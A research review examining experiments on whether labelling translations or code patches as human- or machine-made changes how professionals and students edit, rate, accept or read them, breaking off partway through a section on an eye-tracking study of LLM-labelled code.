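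The participants' experience may matter as well. Working translators have learned what clients expect from post-editing and from revision, so they know which standard to apply when they see the label. The Bologna students had encountered both tasks mainly in class. If the label works by triggering professional habits, it should affect students less.

The professional translators changed a machine translation less when they knew a machine had produced it. This does not fit very well with distrust of machines, which should have led them to change it more. Some of them may still have disliked machine translation, but if so, something else outweighed the effect of that dislike on their editing.

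The texts also left different amounts of room for stylistic changes. Much of the students' text consisted of short descriptions full of technical terms, such as "Haloalkane reactions", and the researchers had supplied a glossary that covered many of the terms. Most of the students were also working from Italian, their first language, into English, which may have made them less confident about rewriting for style. If a "human" label mainly prompts stylistic changes, the effect would have been hard to detect with this text.

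The students' instructions may have had a similar effect, since the researchers had asked both groups not to over-edit. This request could have reduced the preferential changes that were common among the professionals, though it probably didn't remove them altogether. Sánchez Ramos describes another chapter of the same book, by Jean Nitzke and Anne-Kathrin Gros, in which translators made needless edits even with clear guidelines.

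Both experiments also predate the widespread use of large language models for translation. Daems and Macken's design would be worth repeating with a current model, especially on texts whose remaining errors are fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. We can't tell from either experiment whether a "machine" label would help with those errors.

### Labels on individual sentences

In the experiments above, one label covered a whole text, but commercial translators often work on texts that mix sources. Their software searches a translation memory, a database of sentences that people have already translated, and suggests an old translation if it finds the same sentence (an exact match) or a similar one (a fuzzy match). Machine translation can fill the remaining gaps. Some programs show the translator where each suggestion came from, and others show only the filled-in text.

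Teixeira (2011), in *Knowledge of Provenance and its Effects on Translation Performance*, proposed that knowing where a suggestion came from might explain why two earlier studies disagreed. Translators in O'Brien's study could see the source of each suggestion, and machine translations took them about as much effort as fuzzy matches that were 80% to 90% similar to the new sentence. Translators in Guerberof's study could not see the source, and they worked faster and better with machine translations than with fuzzy matches of any kind. Perhaps machine suggestions did better when translators did not know what they were.

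After a pilot with two translators, Teixeira ran a larger test. In *Perceived vs. measured performance in the post-editing of suggestions from machine translation* (2014), ten professionals at a company in Barcelona translated parts of an IBM software manual from English into Spanish. Each worked on two texts of 28 segments. A quarter of the suggestions in each text came from a machine, and the rest were exact or fuzzy matches. For one text, the software marked machine suggestions with an "m" and fuzzy matches with an "f". For the other, it gave no information about origin. Teixeira rotated the texts and the order. Averaging the ten translators' results gives:

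| | Origin shown | Origin hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per 100 words | 207 | 214 |
| Keystrokes as a percentage of characters in the final text | 21 | 13 |
| Weighted errors per 100 words | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Time and errors barely differed. The translators typed considerably more when they could see each suggestion's origin, as eight of the ten did, but the label may not have been the cause. In that condition they also had to insert each suggestion themselves and could ignore it and type a new translation, whereas in the other condition the suggestion was already in place. One translator's typing rose from 13% to 50%, which looks more like writing sentences from scratch than correcting them more carefully. Teixeira acknowledges that the experiment changed both whether translators saw the origin and how they received the suggestions.

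Even without labels, the filled-in layout seems to have suggested that a human had produced the text, so this condition was not neutral either. Seven of the translators said the task felt like an ordinary revision of a text that a colleague had already translated or checked, and some assumed that the text would be better for that reason.

Several translators said in interviews that they treat suggestions differently according to their origin. One reads a machine suggestion "from A to Z" but starts with the source of the proposal for a fuzzy match. Another doesn't look at an exact match when in a hurry. These accounts suggest that labels lead translators to pay more attention to machine-made sentences and less to human ones, which could help or harm the finished text depending on where the errors are. A single label on the whole text can't redirect attention this way, because every sentence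 has the same stated origin.

These descriptions may not match what the translators did. Nearly all of them thought they had made the fewest errors when they could see the origins, but the reviewers' scores show no such advantage. The more detailed analysis in Teixeira's doctoral thesis, *The impact of metadata on translator performance*, did find that the displayed information affected both time and typing, by amounts that depended on the type of suggestion. The 2014 paper reports that performance benefited for exact matches and close fuzzy matches, which came from the database of earlier translations. With fuzzy matches, the software also highlighted the words that differed from the stored sentence, so translators could go straight to the part that needed changing, whereas the "m" beside a machine translation didn't show where a mistake might be.

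## What happens when translators must guess the source, or are told that everything is machine output?

Translation agencies don't always tell revisers where a text came from, and revisers who aren't told may guess from the style. Some researchers have recorded these guesses, and others have prevented them by giving every sentence the same label. Both approaches help show how much of the difference in editing between human and machine drafts comes from the drafts themselves, though neither directly measures the effect of a provenance label.

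### Guessing from the style

Li and Daems asked 16 master's students at Hunan University to revise English translations of two four-sentence Chinese passages. One was from a news text about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's international development program, and the other was from a literary essay about time by Liang Shiqiu. Half the students received a machine translation of the news text and a human translation of the essay, and the other half received the reverse. The translation service DeepL produced the machine versions, and an undergraduate produced the human ones. All four versions matched in the number and weight of their errors.

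The students guessed who or what had translated each text, gave their reasons and revised the translation for publication. The table shows their guesses and the average quality of their revisions, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Text and true source | Correct guesses | Quality if guessed "machine" | Quality if guessed "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, machine | 7 of 8 | 0.20 (7 students) | 0.29 (1 student) |
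| News, human | 4 of 8 | 0.04 (4 students) | 0.20 (4 students) |
| Essay, machine | 6 of 8 | 0.30 (6 students) | 0.29 (2 students) |
| Essay, human | 8 of 8 | no students | 0.01 (8 students) |

The students guessed the source of the essay correctly 14 times out of 16. Random guessing would do at least that well about once in 500 tries. With the news text they guessed correctly 11 times, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in ten. They also took most of the news translations for machine work, which raised their score on the machine version and lowered it on the human one.

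The students judged mainly by how closely the English followed the Chinese. They attributed literal wording, such as a second hand that "move one by one", to a machine and freer wording to a person. In the human-translated news text, for example, the translator had reduced two parallel Chinese phrases to the single word "isolation". Errors were a less reliable clue. The machine had written "the Belt and Road" without "Initiative", and half the students who saw this took it as a sign of a machine. One student concluded the opposite, reasoning that machines usually get terminology right.

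Guessing may be harder with text from large language models. For *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three short stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a human author. Only about 16% told them apart. Farrell's earlier experiment, *Can postgraduate translation students identify machine-generated text?*, found that 23 students mostly struggled with the same task even after a short training session. The texts were not translations, so the students had no source text to compare them with.

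### Did the guess affect the revision?

The clearest differences in Li and Daems's experiment are between the actual machine and human versions. For the essay, average revision quality was 0.30 for the machine version and 0.01 for the human one. This difference of 2.22 standard deviations (Cohen's d) is very large and statistically significant (p = 0.001). For the news text, the averages were 0.21 and 0.12, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). These effect sizes don't measure what the students believed, and the more noticeable errors in the machine versions may explain them.

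Li and Daems also suggest that students revised the news text better when they thought a person had translated it, and the essay better when they thought a machine had. Their data offer little support for this. For the machine version of the essay, the average scores for the two guesses differ by 0.01, or about a seventh of one minor error. For the machine version of the news text, one of the two averages is a single student's score.

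Only the human news text had several students guessing each way. The four who correctly guessed "human" averaged 0.16 more than the four who guessed "machine", a difference of slightly more than one critical error per student. Li and Daems did not test this difference, but their published averages and spread suggest it is roughly 1.5 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.08. Its direction is also the opposite of what Daems and Macken found, which was that human translations ended up better when labeled "machine".

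Li and Daems offer two explanations for their pattern. The students may have been more skeptical of news translated by humans, where a translator's personal views could intrude, and of literature translated by machines. Or they may have had clearer expectations in those cases and so put in more effort. The experiment did not measure skepticism or confidence, so it can't test either explanation. More simply, the guess may have had no effect on the revision.

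### Why a guess differs from an assigned label

When a researcher assigns labels at random, careful revisers are as likely as careless ones to get each label. When revisers guess the source instead, their guesses determine which group they are in, and whatever leads them to a guess may also affect their editing.

Suppose that eight strong revisers each correct four errors and eight weak ones each correct two, whatever they believe about the source. The text is a machine translation, and six of the strong revisers recognize this, but only two of the weak ones do. The eight who guessed "machine" then correct 3.5 errors on average, and the eight who guessed "human" correct 2.5. The difference comes entirely from skill, though it looks as if suspecting a machine made people more careful. The same thing could have happened with the human news text, where the students who recognized the source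 may just have been better readers of English.

The text itself can also create a misleading link between suspecting a machine and editing more. A reviser who meets a stiff, literal sentence may suspect a machine and rewrite the sentence, but would have rewritten it anyway. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) found that human post-editors were more likely to change drafts that followed the original closely, but the correlation was only 0.03, so literal wording in general would explain very little of the editing. A reviser's overall opinion of the text could matter more. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared pairs of translations and, in 28 of 30 cases, thought the one they preferred was the human one. If revisers do the same, they will guess "machine" for translations they already dislike and want to change.

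Asking translators to guess the source may change how they revise. All of Li and Daems's students had to name a source and defend their choice, so they had a reason to look for signs of machine style that an ordinary reviser might never think about. A comparison group that revised the same texts without guessing would show whether guessing changed the revisions.

### Calling everything machine translation

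Fischer and Läubli gave their ten translators a mixture of human and machine segments but told them it was all machine translation, so that they would not try to guess the source of each segment. The researchers also wanted the translators to be equally strict with both halves, and they cite research showing that people's tolerance for translation mistakes depends on whether they believe a machine was involved.

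The translators worked in the language department of a multinational insurance company and checked German texts translated into English, French or Italian. Each had 90 minutes to check 150 segments. They were told to correct spelling and grammar but not style, and to flag wrong terms, omissions and typographical errors. The human-translated segments came from outside translators whom the company regularly hired.

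| | Human segments edited | Machine segments edited | HTER, human | HTER, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 13% | 25% | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| German to French | 28% | 38% | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| German to Italian | 27% | 20% | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The translators edited machine segments significantly more often in English and French. In Italian they edited human segments more often, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.11). The Italian edit rates (HTER) for human and machine segments were still almost equal, because some machine segments needed heavy editing.

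The errors they flagged were also similar. Across the three languages, they marked omissions in 19 of 631 human segments and 18 of 636 machine segments. They marked wrong terms more often in the machine segments (73 against 53), but no type of error differed significantly between the two within any language.

Because the label stayed the same, these differences must come mainly from the text. They apply to machine translation systems from 2020 that Fischer and Läubli had trained partly on the insurance company's own translations and terminology. Current systems might do better, and a general-purpose system from 2020 would probably have done worse.

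Mixing the two sources also created some errors that neither translation contained on its own. The German word *Einzelfirma* (sole proprietorship) appeared seven times in the French document. The human translator had used "raison individuelle" and the machine "entreprise individuelle". After three machine versions, a translator reached the first human one and flagged it as inconsistent. The machine's term matched the company's terminology list, but without a list, whichever term came second would probably have looked wrong. With enough segments, random ordering spreads this problem evenly between the two sources.

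Giving all the text the same label makes the comparison between human and machine text fairer, but the size of the gap may still depend on which label the researcher chooses. If Fischer and Läubli had called everything human, their translators might have edited the machine segments more heavily, as Daems and Macken's professionals did, and the gap might have been wider. Fischer and Läubli suggest trying the reverse deception.

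### When the draft could be from either

In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues told 15 professional post-editors that the Czech translations of some English documents "may be manual or automatic". The drafts came from a human translator and 13 machine systems (11 of the researchers' own, plus Google's and Microsoft's). The editing software showed every draft as an exact match from a translation memory, which normally implies human work, so any reassurance this gave applied equally to all of them.

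The post-editors changed the human drafts least. The similarity between the original draft and the edited text, where 1 means unchanged, was 0.90 for human drafts and 0.75 on average for machine drafts. Editing took about 3.2 seconds per word for human drafts and 4.1 to 8.3 for the machine systems' drafts. No labels identified the human drafts, so the difference must come from the text or from the editors' guesses about its source.

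Some of the variation also comes from the editors. Only one person edited each version of each document, so an unusually slow or heavy-handed editor could noticeably affect a system's result. Among the machine systems, editing time had no clear relationship with translation quality.

In a second round, 17 other professionals reviewed the edited texts. Zouhar and colleagues slipped in two drafts that nobody had edited, the human translation and the output of one of their best systems, partly to see whether people's expectations of the task affected their work. They thought that post-editors would expect to fix more than reviewers would. The similarity scores for the same two drafts in each round were:

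| | Changed by post-editors | Changed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human draft | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Machine draft | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The reviewers changed the machine draft much less than the post-editors had, and less than they changed the human draft. Yet they marked more serious errors in the machine draft (an average severity of 0.83 per sentence, against 0.59 for the human draft), so they did not think it was better. They may have held back because they believed the text had already been post-edited. But Zouhar and colleagues had also told them to correct only true errors and ignore personal preferences, and the reviewers and post-editors were different people. The comparison does show that the same machine draft can receive very different amounts of editing.

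Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, found a larger difference between human and machine drafts. They compared ways of producing high-quality translations, several of which involved professional post-editing. For English to German, editors changed 35% of the human segments and 68% of the segments from GPT-4, which produced the best machine drafts. For Chinese to English, they changed 48% of the human segments and 71% of those from Lan-BridgeMT, the best machine system for that pair.

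The German result is surprising because expert raters had judged the machine draft better, with an average error score of 3.30 per segment against 3.79 for the human draft. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the phrasing is familiar, whereas a machine's less familiar phrasing makes errors stand out.

Another possible explanation is that the drafts contained different types of error. The human draft had more major errors (263 against 211), but the machine draft had far more minor problems with fluency (439 against 242). Editors can notice awkward phrasing just by reading the German, but they can find many major errors only by comparing it with the English. This would also help explain why the extra editing achieved so little. Editors changed almost twice as many segments in the machine draft as in the human one, but the error score improved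 by 0.32 for the machine draft and 0.26 for the human one.

Liu and colleagues don't report what they told the editors about the source, so a label could have contributed to the difference. But they also had a large language model edit the same drafts, and it changed the wording of human translations more than that of the best machine translations in both language pairs. This suggests that a label was not the only cause, since professional pride or distrust of machines can't explain the model's edits. The pattern fits the idea that editors, human or machine, tend to change unfamiliar phrasing.

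### What hiding the source removes, and what it costs

Withholding the source prevents a label from influencing reviewers, but they may still guess. In Teixeira's experiment with ten professionals, two felt that the text without origin markings contained more machine translation than the marked one, although both had the same share. One of the two said that the suggestions in the unmarked text were "always faulty" because they came from a machine. Giving everything the same label works better against such guesses, provided that reviewers believe it.

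Hiding the source also removes information that translators use to decide how much time to spend on each suggestion. In an earlier pilot, Teixeira had two translators work with and without seeing the origin of each suggestion. When the origin was hidden, their speeds on exact matches, which came from a translation the client had already approved, fell from 1,895 to 749 words an hour and from 1,323 to 854. Their speeds on machine suggestions rose from 591 to 825 and from 784 to 814. Their overall speeds hardly changed.

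These figures are only suggestive, because they come from two translators and a handful of sentences of each type. They fit what professionals later told Teixeira about how they treat exact matches. When the origin was hidden, the two translators seem to have spread their effort more evenly, which helps catch mistakes in old translations but is wasteful if nearly all of those translations are correct.

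Falsely labeling every text as machine output could also send reviewers looking for the wrong mistakes. The human version of Li and Daems's essay contained the misspelling "calender", a kind of slip that people often make and machine translation rarely does. Only one of the eight students pointed it out, even though all eight had correctly guessed that a person had translated the text. A reviser who believed it was machine output would have even less reason to check the spelling.

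## Do people rate the same work lower when it is labeled as machine-made?

People often rate the same work lower when they think a machine made it, but the evidence is stronger for stories and other ordinary text than for code or translation. Programmers have sometimes rated code lower when it was labeled as machine-made and sometimes higher. Even when a label changes ratings, there is little evidence that it changes how often reviewers accept the work.

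### A person's patches and a program's patches

*Would You Fix This Code for Me?* (Alarcon, Walter and colleagues, 2020) reports the result that looks most like prejudice against machine-made code. The researchers asked 51 programmers who knew C, with an average of eight years' programming experience, to review five bug fixes. They told one group that the fixes came from Bill, an experienced programmer at a local government contractor, and the other that they came from GenProg, an automatic repair program. GenProg deletes, inserts or replaces statements, borrowing code from elsewhere in the same program, until the program passes all its tests.

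Participants rated each patch from 1 to 7 on trustworthiness, maintainability, transparency and likely performance, and said whether they would use it. Before and after the reviews, they also rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to trust Bill or GenProg with important work.

| | Bill | GenProg |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of patches (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.95 |
| Would use the patch | 75.9% | 41.0% |
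| Trust in the repairer (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.54 |

All three differences are statistically significant. The gap in patch ratings is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large.

But the two groups reviewed different patches. Humans had written the ones credited to Bill, and GenProg had generated the ones credited to it. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the label from any difference in the code. Every patch passed its tests, but a patch that passes can still be hard to follow or maintain.

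The participants' written remarks suggest that the code mattered a lot. They made 81 negative remarks about the transparency of GenProg's patches and 53 about that of the human patches. For performance, the counts were 90 and 42. Negative remarks about the source's reputation were rare, with 9 for GenProg and 13 for Bill. The label may still have had an effect, but most complaints were about qualities that could really have differed between the patches.

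Alarcon and colleagues also dropped one of the five patches from the analysis after seeing the results. Everyone in one of the "Bill" groups would have used it, compared with about 35% in the other, where the code also had explanatory comments at the top. The researchers attribute the 100% to the patch being a tiny, safe change, but that doesn't explain the 35%, since both groups saw the same change.

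The first trust rating is better evidence about the label, because participants gave it before seeing any code. They already trusted GenProg significantly less than Bill. However, they had heard a description of each, and Bill's included his experience, so a novice programmer might not have had the same advantage over GenProg. It is also hard to say exactly what the four trust questions measured, because they came from a scale for employees' trust in their managers and the answers in this first rating were not very consistent (a reliability of 0.45, where 1 is perfect).

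### The same patches under two names

Ryan and colleagues (2019), a team with many of the same members, had already run an experiment in which the code stayed the same. All the patches came from GenProg, but half the participants heard that Bill had written them. Participants saw the code before and after each repair, side by side, along with the test results. The files had roughly 8,000 to 17,000 lines, but each patch changed only 3 to 18.

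The researchers ran this experiment first with 24 students and then with 24 professionals, most of them contractors for the US Department of Defense. On a single question about trustworthiness, scored from 1 to 7, the students gave the patches an average of 4.87 when they thought GenProg had written them and 3.44 when they thought Bill had (p = 0.035). The label accounted for about 20% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Among the professionals, the difference was not significant (p = 0.28).

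The experiment is too small to show that inexperienced programmers trust automatic repair more than experienced ones do, though later papers sometimes summarize it that way. Only 12 people in each sample saw each label, and a 95% interval for the students' difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.7 points. A significant result in one small sample and a nonsignificant one in another could easily come from the same underlying effect. The students had also been programming for six years on average, so they were not beginners, though the professionals averaged 16 years.

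The two samples agree much better on trust in the repairer, which participants again rated from 1 to 5:

| | Before the reviews | After the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Bill | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| Students, GenProg | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| Professionals, Bill | 3.38 | 1.83 |
| Professionals, GenProg | 2.73 | 2.46 |

Both samples trusted Bill more at first. After five patches, their trust in him had fallen sharply, while their trust in GenProg had barely changed. The difference between the two changes was significant in each sample. This is the most convincing result in the experiment because it appeared again in the second sample.

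This result also runs against a common finding in automation research that people lose trust in a machine faster than in a person after a mistake. These patches passed the tests, so they contained no obvious mistakes, but they looked strange. Ryan and colleagues suggest that programmers have firm expectations about how a colleague should fix a bug and few about how GenProg should. An odd but working patch would then count against Bill but be weak evidence about GenProg.

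Some participants may also have doubted that Bill existed. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have believed a person made such changes. If so, the low ratings might partly reflect suspicion of the experiment.

Either explanation can reconcile the two experiments. When Alarcon and colleagues put Bill's name on patches that people had written, trust in both repairers fell somewhat during the reviews, and trust in Bill did not fall significantly more than trust in GenProg. Bill lost his initial advantage only when his name was on code that didn't look like a person's. A "human" label seems to raise expectations, which helps work that looks ordinary and hurts work that looks strange.

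### Human code with a machine's name on it

Neither experiment put GenProg's name on a human patch, which would show what the machine label does to code that looks normal. Huang and colleagues, in their brain-scanner experiment, did something close to this. People had written all 60 of their pull requests, which came from open-source projects and changed fewer than three lines on average. Before each one, a participant saw a profile of its supposed author for five seconds, with a photograph of a woman, a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer. The 36 students who completed the scan produced these results:

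| Label | Accepted | Average review time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

The three acceptance rates differ significantly overall (p < 0.05). Huang and colleagues report that participants were 4% less likely to accept requests labeled as machine-generated, compared with the average for the two human labels. More than half of that gap comes from the unusually high acceptance rate for requests labeled as a woman's. The machine label lowered acceptance by only 1.7 percentage points compared with the man label.

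Chance could easily produce a difference as small as the one between the machine and man labels. The experiment recorded 1,722 decisions, or about 574 for each label. Assuming the decisions are independent, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two labels is nearly 5 points, and the p-value for machine against man is about 0.5. The true effect could be anywhere from a drop of 6 points to a rise of 3. On the same assumption, the 4-point gap between the machine label and the two human labels combined also narrowly misses significance (p is just over 0.05). The clearest difference is the 6.3 points between woman and machine (p = 0.006), but this could reflect either a penalty for machines or a preference for women's requests.

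Each request appeared under only two of the three labels, so each label covered 40 requests, and the man and machine labels had only 20 in common. The acceptance rates for these two labels therefore come partly from different code, which adds some more noise. Random pairing should keep this from systematically favoring either label, but comparing decisions on the 20 shared requests would be a cleaner test.

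The brain scans do little to answer this question, because the main analysis compared only the woman and man labels, and a difference in brain activity between labels would not show whether reviewers judged the code fairly.

The students' comments were much less balanced than their behavior. After the scan, the researchers asked them to compare the changes labeled as machine-generated with those labeled as human. Their answers included 23 remarks that the machine-labeled changes were worse in some way and 8 that they were better. One student found the machine-labeled code more confusing and harder to read. Since none of the code was machine-generated, these remarks must reflect expectations, or chance differences between the requests each student saw under each label.

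The question may have encouraged students to look for a difference. They had just reviewed 60 requests in about an hour, and few could have remembered which ones had the computer picture. A student who had noticed no difference might still have answered with a general opinion of machine-written code. Only four students said they would consider whether a person or a machine had written a request.

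### Readers who think they can tell

Even without a label, readers' beliefs about whether a person or a machine produced a translation line up closely with their preferences. For *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, 15 keen readers compared two English versions of the opening (about 8,000 words) of a recent French, Polish or Japanese novel. One was the published translation, and the other came from a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 translated, reviewed and revised the text. Each reader compared versions of two novels, for a total of 30 comparisons.

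In 30 comparisons, readers preferred the human translation 19 times and correctly identified the machine one 17 times, hardly better than guessing. Yet in 28 comparisons they thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 in which they preferred the machine translation. If their preferences and guesses had been unrelated, about 15 or 16 would have matched.

This could be prejudice. A reader who decides early on that a text is machine-made may enjoy it less from then on. But the preference could also come first, and a reader who finds one version clumsy may conclude that a machine wrote it. As with revisers' guesses, the wording of the text may also cause both the preference and the belief that a machine wrote it.

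The order of the questions doesn't show whether readers' guesses about the source affected their preferences or the other way around. Readers guessed the source of each version just after reading it. At the end, they chose the version they would rather continue with, then said which was more likely to be AI. Their earlier guesses could have influenced the final preference, and their enjoyment while reading could have influenced those guesses.

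Other answers make it plausible that readers often formed a preference before guessing which translation was machine-made. Afterward, 12 of the 15 readers said they had expected machine translation to be worse or easier to spot, which gave them good reason to attribute the version they thought weaker to the machine. Some readers who guessed wrong described the human translation as "flat" or "mechanical", so they were using their opinion of the writing as a clue.

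The two exceptions were readers who preferred the version they believed was machine-made. One preferred the human translation but took its dashes as a sign of AI. The other noticed French sentence structure and concluded that a machine had followed the original too closely. Believing that a version is machine-made therefore doesn't always decide which one a reader prefers.

These results may depend on the language. In a small follow-up with translations into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, four of five readers identified the machine version, often from unnatural phrasing carried over from the original. Readers who can recognize machine translation may dislike it for reasons other than prejudice.

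### Labels assigned by the researcher

To find out whether believing that a work is machine-made lowers its ratings, researchers have to control what raters believe. Asscher and Glikson (2021), in *Human evaluations of machine translation in an ethically charged situation*, did this in an online study of 284 people, some of them professional translators. Participants all judged the same translation, made for an immigrant worker dealing with someone more powerful, but the researchers told some that a machine had produced it and others that a human translator had.

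Both translators and non-translators gave lower ratings to the version labeled as machine-made. They thought it was less accurate and reliable, less able to convey cultural and emotional differences, and less likely to help the worker.

The effect may have been stronger, however, because participants had to imagine a vulnerable person relying on the translation and may have felt that such a person deserved a human translator. A rating of how much the translation would help is partly a judgment about whether a machine should be used. The same label might matter less on a software manual. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and opinions of machine translation may have changed since.

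More recent evidence on translation is less direct. *Reading without knowing* (Zhang, Xie and Hu, 2026) compared readers' reactions to human and AI translations of literary excerpts and found no significant difference in perceived quality or in several kinds of empathy. Readers responded mostly to features of the text. But when the researchers prompted them to consider that AI might have been involved, some changed their minds and explained their new opinion by what they thought machines could or couldn't do.

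This shows how a label could lower a rating after someone has read and judged a text, but not how often that would happen. A researcher who raises the possibility of AI also hints that readers should reconsider their first answer, and some may revise it out of politeness or to avoid seeming naive.

Experiments with other kinds of text give stronger evidence. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2025) covers rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters could not tell the human and AI texts apart without labels. With labels, they favored the texts marked "Human Generated" by a preference score of more than 30%, and they still favored the texts with that label when the researchers swapped the labels.

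The pattern also holds for creative writing. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT, and some were told that a person had written them. Readers consistently gave lower ratings when they believed a machine was the author, whether they read poetry or prose, and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots.

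In *Label Effects*, both people and large language models acting as judges trusted the same information more when its label named a human author rather than an AI. A firm that replaces its human raters with a model would therefore still need to hide the labels to remove this bias.

Given these experiments, a "machine" label would probably lower ratings of many translations too, but the size of the effect is harder to predict. A reader of a poem may care about the experience behind it, which a machine doesn't have. Someone checking a translated contract cares mainly whether it matches the original, and can compare the two. The label should have less influence when a reviewer has a good way to test the work and uses it.

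### Do lower ratings lead to more rejections?

The code experiments are the best place to look for a link between ratings and acceptance, because they recorded both opinions and decisions:

| Experiment | Was the code the same under both labels? | Opinions | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarcon and colleagues | No | Favored the human patches | Favored the human patches |
| Ryan and colleagues, students | Yes | Favored the "GenProg" label | No significant difference (p = 0.08) |
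| Ryan and colleagues, professionals | Yes | No significant difference in patch ratings | No significant difference (p = 0.24) |
| Huang and colleagues | Partly | Remarks were mostly against the machine | Machine and man labels nearly equal |

Reviewers' opinions and decisions clearly changed together only in the experiment where the patches themselves differed. Bertram and colleagues also found that the label changed some ratings of a patch but did not significantly change whether reviewers accepted it.

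One reason may be that a small drop in ratings changes decisions only on borderline work. Suppose a reviewer accepts any patch they would rate 4 or higher out of 7, and a "machine" label takes half a point off every rating. The label then changes decisions only on patches that would otherwise have scored between 4 and 4.5. If 2 patches in 100 are in that range, the acceptance rate falls by 2 percentage points. If 20 are, it falls by 20 percentage points, although the average rating drops by half a point in both cases.

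Small experiments are also worse at detecting changes in decisions than changes in ratings. Ryan and colleagues had about 60 decisions per label in each sample, so they could have missed even a difference of 15 percentage points. Huang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, and their results make a big effect of the machine label unlikely, at least for students reviewing very short changes under time pressure.

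A lower rating for work labeled as machine-made is weak evidence that reviewers will reject or edit more of it. Asscher and Glikson found that people who rated the supposed machine translation lower had a stronger wish to intervene, but they wanted to change the original message, perhaps to make it safer to translate. In Daems and Macken's study, the professionals, who could edit the translation itself, changed machine output less when they knew its origin.

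## Does the label change how long programmers look, and where?

Programmers may look longer at code labeled as machine-generated, but the evidence comes mainly from one experiment, and its label did more than name the code's source. In an earlier, much smaller experiment, the label did not reliably change how long students took, though it may have shifted their attention from the code to its tests.

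### Patches credited to a person or a repair tool

Bertram and colleagues recorded the eye movements of ten computer science students as they reviewed six patches to jFreeChart, a large Java project for drawing charts. The students had been programming for 4.5 years on average. All six patches repaired real bugs from the project's history. People had written four, and an automated program repair tool had produced the other two. For each student, however, the researchers randomly credited three patches to a repair tool called jGenProg and three to a programmer called David Gilbert.

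The author's name appeared in a bug report, along with a summary of the bug, the tests that had failed and the proposed change. Students could browse the whole project and had up to ten minutes to accept or reject each patch. These are the averages:

| | "Human" label | "Machine" label |
|---|---|---|
| Time per patch | 350 seconds | 348 seconds |
| Patches accepted | 52% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 65% |
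| Number of fixations | 339 | 353 |
| Length of a fixation | 232 milliseconds | 254 milliseconds |
| Length of a saccade | 103.5 pixels | 101.6 pixels |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Average review times differed by only two seconds, but ten students are too few to establish that the label had no effect. Their review times varied a lot, with standard deviations of 141 seconds under the human label and 178 under the machine label. Treating the 30 or so reviews under each label as independent gives a rough margin of error of 80 seconds for the difference in time, so the label could have added a minute to a six-minute review without the researchers detecting it. The margin for the difference in acceptance rates is about 25 percentage points.

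The gaze averages are also inconclusive. Under the machine label, all three differ slightly in the direction Bertram and colleagues expected distrust to produce, but chance could easily explain the differences (p-values range from 0.3 to 0.8). In the brain-scanner experiment, Huang and colleagues also found no significant effect of the stated author on overall gaze measures, although the 25-second limit on each review left little room for gaze to differ.

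### Reading the tests instead of the code

Students may have divided their time differently even though the total was the same. Bertram and colleagues added up fixation time in five areas: the bug report, the file containing the patch, the patched functions, the test file, and the tests that applied to the patch. They report that students looked more at the code when they thought a person had written the patch, and more at the tests when they thought a machine had.

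The F value and p-value they report for this shift don't match. Their main test of whether the label changed how students divided their looking time among the areas gave F(1, 5) = 2.149 with p < 0.05. F compares the variation that goes with an effect to the variation left over. The numbers in brackets, called degrees of freedom, determine how large F must be to count as significant. With 1 and 5 degrees of freedom, F must be above 6.6 for p to be below 0.05, and a value of 2.149 gives a p-value of about 0.2.

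The error could be in the degrees of freedom, the numbers in brackets. Huang and colleagues, whose team shares three members with Bertram and colleagues', used similar notation for a test with four areas: F(1, 3) = 4.43, p = 0.005. As written, those figures give a p-value of about 0.13. They fit the reported 0.005 if the 3 is the number of areas minus one and should come first, and the second number was left out. Read the same way, Bertram and colleagues' result has a p-value of about 0.06 at best, which is much closer to the threshold but still misses it.

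In a separate comparison, programmers looked significantly more at the relevant code under the human label (p < 0.05), which also supports the shift. But the main test relied on the aligned rank transform, a method for data that don't follow a bell curve. *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform* (Tsandilas and Casiez) points to findings that this method may produce too many false positives with some kinds of data. The study also had only ten participants, so the shift needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

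If the shift is real, it could make a review better or worse, and tracking where reviewers look would not show which. A careful reviewer might read the tests to find what they fail to cover, while a less careful one might read the same tests, see that the patch passes and accept it.

After the session, the students rated the "human" patches higher for readability and style (p = 0.008 for the two combined) but the "machine" patches higher for overall quality (p = 0.003). They were also more willing to trust the tool than the programmer with a critical task (p = 0.001). They may have expected a machine's code to work but to be unpleasant to read. Bertram and colleagues suggest that the low readability ratings may help explain the shift in attention, since a reviewer who finds code hard to read might check the tests instead.

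### Human code labeled as an LLM's

Khojah and colleagues recruited their 32 practitioners from 20 software organizations, with an average of seven years in the industry. They had up to ten minutes for each of the four Python files, which averaged 77 lines. The researchers tracked how participants read seven passages of 2 to 25 lines. Each passage carried the LLM label for some participants but not others.

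Khojah and colleagues analyzed the recordings with Bayesian statistics. This method starts with a range of plausible values for an effect and gives each value a probability based on how well it predicts the recorded data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the total probability. The researchers count an effect as credible if this interval excludes zero.

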